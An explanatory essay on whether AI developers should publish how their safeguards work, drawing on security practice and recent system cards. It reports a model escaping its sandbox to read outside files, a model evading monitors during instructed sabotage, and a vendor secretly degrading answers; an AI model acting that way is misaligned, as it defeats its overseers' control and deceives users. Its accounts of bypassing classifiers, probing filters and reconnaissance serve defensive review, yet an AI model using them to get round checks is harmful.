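# Threat modelling AI transparency documents before publication

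## What AI transparency documents contain and what a hostile reader looks for

An AI transparency document is any published account of an AI system's design, testing, limits, risks or governance. AI developers write most of them, usually to accompany a new model, but companies that build products on other firms' models also write them. The intended readers are customers, regulators, researchers, journalists and people affected by the system. But anyone can read them, including someone who wants the system to do what its maker has tried to prevent. Threat modelling a document before publication means asking, while the text can still be changed, what that person could do with it.

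### From model cards to risk reports

AI transparency documents began with the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model and sets out its intended uses, the uses it does not suit and its test results for different groups of people. They accepted that some details might be too sensitive to publish, but they had in mind private information and proprietary training methods, and the passage does not mention attackers.

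Most model cards still contain little that would interest a hostile reader. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents of five leading developers and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and found 947 different section names. Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. Only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and much of that was superficial.

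Most of the documents that matter here come from the largest developers, who now publish system cards, which describe a model together with the safeguards around it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine and the system to the whole car. They sort a system card's contents into four categories: the system's purpose, details of the model and its data, how well it performed, and its limitations and known biases. The last category covers known weaknesses, which is why they think it is perhaps the most useful to a company adopting the system, and why a hostile reader would turn to it too.

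AI transparency documents vary in name and format. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards. Meta has published 22 of them for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, in language that ordinary users can follow. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose. Google publishes a short model card alongside other documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, these were a report on severe risks and a supplement on test methods, according to Samadi (2026) in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Samadi compared eight such releases and argues that the card has become a public case that a model is fit to release. Making that case can take many pages, and the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 ran to 124.

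Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), its possible welfare, and its general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and covers much the same topics. Its change log had six entries in the first four weeks, so whoever approves such a document will probably have to approve it more than once.

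A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic issues a system card with every release and periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, which explains how their capabilities, the feared harms and the precautions relate to one another. The file name of the August 2026 report marks it as a redacted version of a fuller report. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which Samadi also examined, describes the risk before and after safeguards.

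Failure-mode disclosures, which describe how a system goes wrong, mostly appear inside these longer documents. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

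Developers will probably publish more of this material, partly because laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of it. Researchers are also asking for more. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security information to machine learning documentation standards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want system cards to include numbered entries for safety hazards, modelled on the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that users can tell which flaws a developer has fixed.

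### Guardrails and bypasses

A guardrail is any measure that stops or detects forbidden use of an AI system. Some guardrails are in the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model. Classifiers are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block forbidden ones, access rules determine who may use the system, and monitoring checks for misuse as it happens or afterwards.

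Anthropic's newest release combines several of these. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. Vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. The guardrails are therefore the only difference between the product anyone can buy and the one reserved for vetted customers, so someone who gets past them has the restricted product for that task.

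A bypass is a way of making an AI system do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through the wording of requests. Developers acknowledge that bypasses are possible. Anthropic calls jailbreaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and it grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

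Published test results may cover only some of a product's defences. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the Astra model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use, and warns that the scores measure one layer of several. A customer or attacker who misses that warning will underrate the product's defences.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modelling comes from software security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a working group of practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Most current methods rest on four questions, which Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014:

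1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The questions are deliberately worded in plain language. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that executives and engineers tend to worry about different things and use different vocabularies, but both can answer "What can go wrong?" without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The fourth covers whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time. Shostack thinks the Manifesto's softer wording, "a good enough job", suits beginners but draws attention away from the long run.

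Shostack also insists that the questions are not tied to any technology, and suggests using them for anything from crossing a busy street to making a corporate decision, so they also apply to documents. The case for asking them early is, if anything, stronger for a document than for software. A team can patch a program after release, but editing a web page does not make people forget what they have read or delete the copies they have saved.

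### The same questions, asked of a document

A team threat modelling a transparency document examines the draft and the guardrails it describes. The guardrails are what needs protecting, and the adversary is a reader. A sentence, alone or combined with other public facts, could make a guardrail easier to bypass. The team may reword that sentence, move it to a version with fewer readers, fix the weakness before describing it, or publish the sentence as it stands. The team can judge how well it did only later, for instance by checking whether reports of new bypasses trace back to the text.

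Threat modelling a transparency document is different from threat modelling the AI system it describes, though both go by the same name and often involve the same document. Anthropic's system card uses "threat model" for scenarios in which the AI contributes to harm. In one, the model helps a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. In another, an AI system with wide access takes harmful actions and hides them from its overseers. The purpose of these threat models is to protect the public from a malicious user or the model itself. A security team's threat model of an AI product instead covers threats to customer data and servers. An organisation can do both kinds of threat modelling thoroughly without considering what its account of them reveals.

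Insiders are badly placed to guess what a hostile reader will look for, because they already know everything in the draft. Shostack, in a paper on threat modelling and power, notes that people outside the team that made a system analyse it with different information, skills and choices. The paper's examples are researchers, consumers and people facing a new government system, but an attacker is an outsider too. A good transparency document gives all of them more of the information that insiders have.

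The table lists the kinds of statement a hostile reader would look for, with examples from the two September 2026 system cards. The right-hand column is inference about what someone might try to learn, not evidence that anyone has used these passages.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a hostile reader might hope to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What a guardrail covers | Anthropic explains which kinds of search for software flaws Fable 5.1 allows and which it blocks | Where the boundary runs |
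| How a guardrail works | Anthropic describes a first screen on all traffic and a second model that examines what the screen flags | How many layers there are, and of what sort |
| Test results by subject | OpenAI gives separate refusal rates for biology, violence and cybersecurity | Which area is weakest |
| Bypasses found in testing | Anthropic describes the pattern behind most of one tester's candidate bypasses | A starting point, if the weakness remains |
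| Limits of monitoring | OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors | Where detection is thin |

The row on testing shows how hard these passages are to judge. Trajectory Labs, the company that did the testing, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. It produced no complete working exploit with that model alone and found no universal jailbreak. It did report 11 candidate bypasses, and Anthropic explains in general terms that ten of them came about through requests that its policy allows individually. Customers deciding whether to trust the safeguards need that explanation, because the count of 11 alone would mislead them, but it is also the part of the passage that would most interest an attacker.

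Two measures help to separate such cases. One is the attacker's gain: what a hostile reader can do with a statement that they could not have done as cheaply without it. The other is discoverability, which here means how easily an attacker could learn the fact without being told. (Anthropic uses the same word for how easily someone could obtain a jailbreak technique.)

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes two restrictions on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, that differed in how easily users could discover them. When its reporter asked the model "What is protein?", the request was downgraded to a weaker model. Anyone with an account could have learned from that one question that the biology filter was very broad. The second restriction appeared on page 13 of the system card, where Anthropic disclosed that it would give worse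 answers, with no visible sign, to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Users could hardly have discovered this by probing. Readers found the sentence at once, AI researchers objected loudly, and by late the next evening Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with a visible one.

Those readers were critics, not attackers, and the disclosure served its purpose by exposing a policy that many people thought wrong. But the episode shows that a publisher can't assume a sentence deep in a very long document will go unnoticed. Some people read every edition. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through each new Anthropic card looking for changes since the last one. An attacker can make the same comparison, so a reviewer has to consider what changed between editions as well as the new text.

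### Where the proposal comes from

In *The AI Transparency Paradox*, Winters, of the American cybersecurity firm GuidePoint Security, argues that many organisations treat transparency as a communications exercise and write their documents without the security team. According to Winters, attackers can use published failure modes to guide their tests and explanations of guardrails to try to get round them. A list of outside components shows them which suppliers to target, and even a general description of training data may help them plant corrupt data. Winters writes that few organisations formally threat-model these documents, and wants this review to become "as routine as legal signoff".

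The article is weak evidence about current practice. Winters cites no survey for "few organizations" and gives no case of an attacker using a transparency document. Winters is also a senior product marketing manager, and the article ends by offering GuidePoint Security's services, including AI governance threat modelling. The company has also promoted its AI governance work in a press release. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the only support for the claim that the practice is rare comes from a company selling related services.

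Nobody appears to have surveyed whether organisations read their AI transparency documents as an attacker would before publishing them. The nearest figures cover only record-keeping. They come from a survey of over 300 AI practitioners and decision-makers, described in *Close Your AI Model Governance Gap* by Anaconda, a software company that sells governance tools. According to Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap*, the survey found that 83% of organisations document where their foundation models came from and 81% keep records of what those models depend on.

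Winters may well still be right. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers, safety staff and communications teams who usually work apart, though they give no count either. In such a firm, a security reader could easily never see the draft. But Anthropic's risk report contains redactions, so at least one large developer evidently does consider what to keep out of public view. "Few" could be true of organisations in general but not of the handful whose documents an attacker would most want to read.

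There are four main positions on what to publish. Some people would publish openly how safeguards work, because they think outside scrutiny finds weaknesses that secrecy only hides. Others would withhold the details, since most readers don't need them and a single detail may be enough for an attacker. A third group, including Winters, would review each document before release and publish in tiers, with different levels of detail for the public, customers and regulators. A fourth would let independent outsiders check whatever a developer withholds, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's own account.

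## The case for publishing how safeguards work

People who want developers to publish how their guardrails work mostly borrow their argument from computer security, but it began with ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for secure military communications. Under the one now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that sender and receiver share. The mathematician Claude Shannon later turned this into a rule that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

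The principle is practical advice about what an army can expect to keep secret. Many people have to know how a cipher machine works, the machine stays in service for years, and sooner or later the enemy captures one. Only a few people need any given key, and they can replace it the same day. If security depends only on the key, the army has less to guard and can recover when a key is lost.

### How computer security turned against secrecy

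"Security by obscurity" means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how computer security turned against it and ask what AI developers can learn from that. They accept that obscurity can help, because an attacker facing a well-built system with a secret design has to work out the design first. But they object to making it the main defence, because it gives the owner a false sense of security and hidden designs tend to end up weaker over time.

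The change took decades. In the late 1980s and 1990s, people shared software flaws through email chains and online magazines, and researchers who reported them often met legal threats and attacks on their reputations. Many companies now pay outsiders for such reports. RSA, an encryption company, offered prizes as early as 1991 for finding weaknesses in its system, and people eventually claimed some of them. NIST, the American standards agency, chooses encryption standards through open competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description of its design. Companies then use the winning designs even in products they otherwise keep secret.

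Hall and colleagues also discuss anonymised data. Organisations used to remove the names from sensitive records, such as people's Netflix histories, and post the rest online. Experts had doubts, but the practice changed only after researchers published working attacks that matched names to the records. Those attacks helped lead to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. The example is also a warning to publishers, because nobody could take back the data already online.

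These arguments leave room for developers to delay publishing some details or withhold them. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker and allow time for a fix before publishing. Openness also does little unless people examine what is published. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the testing that would find flaws. A developer that describes its guardrails in detail but bans people from testing them takes on the risk of publishing and gets little of the scrutiny meant to justify it.

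### Publishing the threat model itself

Security engineers usually treat the threat model as part of a product's specification, because it records what the product does and does not protect against. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) argues that companies should release it. A customer who hears only that a product is secure can't tell whether the maker considered the threats that customer cares about. A hospital choosing between two infusion pumps, for example, could see from the published threat models that one sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while the other lets the hospital store them on site.

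Some organisations already publish their threat models. SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists, has a public one, and so does Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software in the cloud. Meta has published one for the AI features it is adding to WhatsApp. Apple and Google published a list of risks and defences for their COVID contact-alert system. Many critics had been objecting to designs they had imagined, and the document let them argue about the real one. Kohnfelder and Shostack did no formal survey and leave their claims for later research to test. Shostack saw an early example at Zero-Knowledge Systems, a privacy company, where publication prevented some criticism.

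Kohnfelder and Shostack address the objection that a published threat model helps attackers. They reply that it describes how a product is defended, so if a passage would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that its maker should fix. They add that determined attackers work out the details for themselves. Iran presumably kept the workings of its Natanz nuclear plant secret, for example, and the Stuxnet malware got in anyway. They do allow some secrets, such as the details of the hidden features that banknotes are known to contain for spotting forgeries. If those details leaked, the special paper and the other defences would still make a note hard to forge.

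Even some strong advocates of openness concede that almost any technical document helps attackers a little. Their pre-publication checklist therefore includes a review of how malicious readers might use the text, though they expect it to find few problems.

Mavaddat's *Should We Publish Threat Models?* raises two objections to an earlier essay version of the proposal. The first is that a threat model may not hold outside its designers' assumptions about what needs protecting and in what setting. A customer who uses the component in a different setting may read "mitigated" as a guarantee and be less safe than a customer who had read nothing. The second is that a threat model detailed enough to be useful is usually too sensitive to share. The useful details, such as which threats the company prioritised and what happens when a defence fails, show an attacker where the trade-offs are.

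The objection about assumptions seems to be a reason to state them, not to keep the document private. Kohnfelder and Shostack make much the same point when they write that a component on a private network faces different threats from one on the open internet. This matters a good deal for AI, because companies build products on other firms' models and may add tools or users that the developer never tested the model with.

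The dilemma is harder to answer, and Shostack, in *Publish your threat model!*, responds mainly with questions. Cloud companies already publish lists of which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. If a company adds the likely threats to such a list, and then the defences, when does the list become a threat model? These questions suggest that a document could be useful if it said more than a slogan but less than a full internal threat model, but neither side has measured how much such a document would help customers or attackers.

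### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Kohnfelder and Shostack also argue that European companies will soon have little choice but to publish their threat models. The European Union's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products, including some high-risk AI systems. It obliges manufacturers to put a cybersecurity risk assessment in each product's technical documentation. Kohnfelder and Shostack write that a threat model is an essential part of such an assessment, and that the rule is therefore "tantamount to requiring" publication.

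That reading goes too far, because the act requires manufacturers to disclose some failure modes to users but not to release a whole threat model. Under Article 13, manufacturers keep the technical documentation for market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, and must hand over what those authorities need when they give a reason for asking. Users get the separate information and instructions listed in Annex II, which must warn them of known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

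Shostack is more careful when writing alone, saying only that the act "seems to require" publication and predicting that somebody's lawyers will disagree. The documentation duty applies from December 11, 2027, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 31 CRA*, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. Until a regulator rules otherwise, a company that published its threat model to comply with the act would be giving the public a document it owes only to the authorities.

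### What Anthropic published about Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a detailed example of openness about an AI guardrail. It recounts how the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its launch. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's cyber guardrails. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

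After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of industrial, telecom or payment systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
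| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, research on people or networks from open sources, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Finding software flaws appears in two rows because Anthropic judges it by what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help defenders find and fix flaws that many models can find, but the classifiers should block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The boundary will move as other models improve, and Anthropic warns that it may also change the categories as it learns from experience.

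The large fraction of blocked requests in the third row comes from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Because a classifier makes mistakes in both directions, Anthropic sets it to block even requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look very clearly safe. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that it would refuse many legitimate users. The margin also makes some bypasses less serious, since someone who gets past the classifier may only get answers to harmless requests that it would have blocked. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor in this sense.

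An attacker who reads the list learns roughly which requests are blocked. Attackers could already discover much of this, because Fable 5 tells users when it blocks a request. Understanding AI also found two papers that explain Anthropic's approach in detail, so how the filters work was not much of a secret either. The list doesn't include the threshold at which a classifier fires or the examples used to train it. So the attacker probably just saves some time and gets a clearer idea of which requests Anthropic worries about most.

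Publication gives honest readers a way to check the company's claims. Anthropic wrote that the Amazon technique involved only routine defensive work. But in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the published list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category. An outsider can therefore ask whether Anthropic was right to use the word "minor". Anthropic's answer is that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Without the list, readers would have had no stated boundary for judging that exchange.

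### System prompts are not secrets

One well-known trick is to get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. Anthropic says this is not a cybersecurity risk and that it doesn't intend to prevent it. The company publishes the prompts itself, so an attacker who extracts one gains nothing.

Companies that build on other firms' models may be more guarded about their own prompts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises them in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers can work out many of a product's rules by using the product and watching how it responds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP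 published a new edition of its list in August 2026. According to SecureFlag, the entry on system prompts now covers all the hidden text that a model receives.

OWASP acknowledges that leaks can do harm. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has the daily transaction limit in its prompt, which could help an attacker get round the limit. OWASP's remedy is for the bank's own software to enforce the limit, whatever the chatbot agrees to, so that an attacker who knows the figure can't do much with it. Passwords and database details should not be in the prompt at all. A company that has made these changes can describe or even publish its prompt at little risk. If a company is afraid to do so, its safeguards probably have a weakness it should fix.

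### What plays the part of the key

The analogy with cryptography is weaker for trained guardrails, such as learned refusals and classifiers, because they have nothing quite equivalent to a cipher's key. A cipher's owner picks the key at random, keeps it separate from the design and can replace it in moments.

The nearest equivalent to a cipher's key is the classifier's weights, the numbers set during training, which Anthropic keeps private. But an attacker can find a harmful request that the classifier lets through without having the weights. They can try one wording after another and may learn something from each refusal, whereas guessing the key to a good cipher is hopeless because there are too many possible keys and a near miss reveals nothing. A defender also knows the cipher's key, but nobody chose which harmful requests the classifier would let through and the developer has no list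 of them, so an attacker may find one first.

Two other parts of the system come closer to working like a key. Anthropic can adjust the width of the safety margin, but each increase makes the system less useful to legitimate users. Access controls are a better fit because a vetted customer's login is a key. The company can cancel it at once, and explaining how vetting works doesn't reveal the password. Following OWASP's advice to enforce permissions outside the model in effect moves as much of the defence as possible to where Kerckhoffs's principle applies.

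Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, point out other gaps in the comparison. In ordinary software the design is separate from the data, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private. Developers also train and test models against numerical targets, which people can game once they know them. They know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful just because people know how it works. Hall and colleagues still lean towards publishing the targets, since outsiders can't properly analyse a system without them. They also mention a suggestion that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because flaws in both are hard to fix.

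### How fast a developer can change a guardrail

Defenders of openness can answer that a developer can retrain a guardrail after a bypass comes to light. Anthropic did this between the export order of June 12 and the end of that month, when it trained a new cyber classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That is quick for a trained system, but very slow compared with changing a key. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The model was offline for nearly all of those 18 days, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had been using the bypass while Anthropic worked on the fix.

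A more careful revision took longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. They wanted to block less, and in tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Retraining can clearly change a guardrail a lot, but the Amazon figure covers only one technique, and a new classifier could still miss some of the same things as the old one. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows a higher score for those that will take a long time to patch.

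The other answer is that no single guardrail has to stop every attack. Someone who gets past one of Anthropic's layers may fail at the next, or monitoring may catch them afterwards. Anthropic also invites researchers to submit bypasses and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This argument is reasonable, provided that the layers don't all miss the same attacks.

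Openness can also push a developer to build stronger safeguards. After the row over Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, Anthropic explained why it had hidden them in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe visible guardrails, "so they have to be robust", and that takes time. It said hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic has since called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The change is in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but the statement implies that visible guardrails take longer to build and probably block more harmless requests.

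These answers make a good case for publishing a guardrail's general design, meaning what it covers, what layers it has and what it isn't meant to stop. They give less reason to publish a specific weakness that the developer knows about but can't yet fix. Kohnfelder and Shostack say they have met that problem only in products already on the market that had to stay compatible with older versions, and that they would tell customers even then. The problem may be normal in AI, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Security researchers' custom of publishing once there is a fix doesn't settle what to do about weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix.

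## The case for withholding details of safeguards

People who favor withholding details usually accept that the public should know what a guardrail is for and roughly how well it works. They object to publishing details that make it easier to bypass, such as the score at which a filter blocks a request, the subjects that nobody tested, or an unfixed weakness. Their case is strongest for weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, because publishing those can't lead to a quick repair.

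### True information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public.

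A transparency document can reveal data, reveal ideas and direct attention. The exact setting of a filter is data. The fact that testers got past the filter with a certain kind of request is an idea, even if the document omits the requests themselves. A table that ranks a product's guardrails from strongest to weakest directs attention, even if every figure in it has already been published.

The attention hazard matters most here, because it applies even when a fact is already public, which is a common defence of publishing it. Most of the countless ways to attack something fail, so much of an attacker's effort goes into searching for one that works. Bostrom concludes from this that the better defenders become at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their findings are to an enemy. A good system card contains such findings, because the developer has paid experts to look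 for weaknesses, sorted the results and written them up clearly.

Bostrom catalogued possible harms but did not try to establish how common or serious they are. A reviewer can use the catalogue as a list of things to look for, but it is no reason to expect them in any particular document.

### Reading as reconnaissance

Security specialists treat reading about a target as an early stage of an attack. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020, last updated July 2026). *ATLAS* groups attackers' techniques by purpose, and one purpose is reconnaissance.

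Several reconnaissance techniques require only reading. Attackers search a company's research papers and technical blogs to learn how it uses AI. They look up known weaknesses in that class of model and existing attack tools. They also search the company's website for technical details of its products. A system card is relevant to all three searches because it is a technical document about a product's weaknesses, published on its maker's website. MITRE grades these techniques "Demonstrated" and probing a live system "Realized".

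A published fact can help an attacker a little even when they could have discovered it by probing the system. Someone who probes a system has to send it requests, and the operator may limit them, log them or close the account. MITRE recommends limiting requests partly because this makes it slower and more expensive to discover how a system behaves. Someone who downloads a system card can learn the same fact without sending any suspicious requests.

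MITRE advises defenders to limit what they release about the technology in their products and about the data, algorithms and model designs they use in production. It also advises them to consider withholding researchers' names and department structures, from which an outsider might infer technical details. A company that followed all of this advice would have trouble publishing an ordinary model card, since nearly every card describes the model's architecture. The ATLAS entries don't cover what honest readers would lose, so they are a better guide to what attackers look for than to what a company should publish.

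### Five kinds of statement

An attacker who knows how a safeguard fails knows where to start. For instance, someone who learned the pattern behind Trajectory Labs' candidate bypasses of Fable 5.1 could skip much of the testing that produced them. This advantage shrinks once the developer fixes the weakness, but it may not disappear, because a fix for one version of a failure can miss similar ones. Failure rates can also help attackers. Someone who knows only that a guardrail sometimes fails might give up after ten attempts, but learning that it fails one time in fifty would give them a reason to keep trying.

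Descriptions of guardrails vary in how much they help attackers. Saying only that a product has an input filter gives them almost no help, since they will assume it has one. Listing the filter's categories helps them more. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Ontology* explains that an attacker can learn which categories a model distinguishes either by querying it repeatedly or by reading its documentation, so a published list spares the attacker the queries. Publishing a threshold helps even more, because it indicates how suspicious a request can look before it triggers the filter. For AI systems that make predictions, MITRE recommends hiding or rounding the confidence scores that users see, which makes it harder to adjust an input step by step until it gets through. Publishing a threshold would undo some of that protection.

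Details of test coverage also indicate what testers didn't try. If a card reports tests in English on short conversations, a reader may guess that other languages and longer conversations received less attention, and that the guardrails are weaker there. The guess about weakness will often be wrong, since a guardrail can work well in conditions that nobody tested. But it takes no effort to make, and it helps an attacker decide what to try first.

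An attacker can exploit components that a company gets from outside. Many companies adapt an open model that anyone can download. An attacker who knows which one can practise on a copy, where the company's request limits and monitoring don't apply. MITRE calls such a copy a proxy model. The attacker can also go after a supplier of software, data or models instead of the company.

A system's components include the firms that supply its workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Such a person could have learned where to apply from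 a document that described the arrangement during those months. Anthropic published its account in August 2026, after closing the gap, when the same facts were much less useful to an attacker. It reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Knowing a developer's training-data sources can help an attacker plant corrupt material where the developer will collect it, or build a more realistic proxy. Planted material can affect only later models, because the current one is already trained, so the risk of planting depends on whether the developer will use the same source again. Winters thinks even high-level descriptions can help attackers. That seems doubtful for a phrase like "public web pages and licensed books", which would fit almost any large developer, but more plausible for a named dataset that outsiders can edit. Developers aren't completely free to withhold this information,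 because a 2024 California law, AB 2013, requires them to publish information about the data behind generative AI systems.

AI models also read these documents. MITRE notes that attackers may use AI services to gather and analyse public information at scale, so a detail deep in a 200-page card is no longer hard to find. A later model may also learn from published tests in training and then do well on them without being any safer. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had one of its Claude models review part of the August risk report, and the review found that a mechanism for excluding certain data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. This is a good reason to withhold exact test questions even when the results are public.

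### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

A list of what attackers might want doesn't settle whether to publish, because defenders may want the same facts more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare how much publication helps each side. The paper responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay relied on ideas from software security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these critics had adopted that field's case for disclosure without checking whether the conditions behind it held for AI.

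Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it or heard it from one another. Whether they can use it depends on whether they will read and understand it, how much else they need, and how easily knowledge of a defence converts into an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the last point with Grover, a model that both wrote fake news articles and detected them. When its makers removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they then trained the detector on many of those articles. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles in this way, which is one reason not to give it away freely.

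Publication helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge and can apply it, if it brings more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if defenders can spread that solution without too much effort or expense. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing.

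The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For a transparency document, the zone probably excludes the best attackers, who can find most weaknesses unaided, and casual users, who can't turn a general description into a working bypass. A general insight is most useful to fairly expert readers, while worked examples or code would let much less skilled people use it. A publisher can therefore publish a finding but reduce the number of people it helps by leaving out the examples.

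Shevlane and Dafoe use locks as an example of a flaw without a quick fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and that would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where people expect to publish flaws.

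The table compares an ordinary software flaw, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe it, with a guardrail weakness that nobody can yet fix. The right-hand column applies their conditions to a case they did not discuss.

| Condition | Ordinary software flaw | Guardrail weakness with no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would find it anyway | Fairly likely | Likely if normal use exposes it, less so if it took specialists days to find |
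| Attackers can use it | Sometimes with very little skill, if someone supplies the code | Depends on how much the document explains |
| The defender already knows | Often not, until someone reports it | Yes, since the developer is the one disclosing it |
| An effective solution exists | Usually, often within weeks | Not yet |
| The defender can spread a solution | Easily, through automatic updates | Easily on the developer's own servers, but hardly at all once people have downloaded the model |

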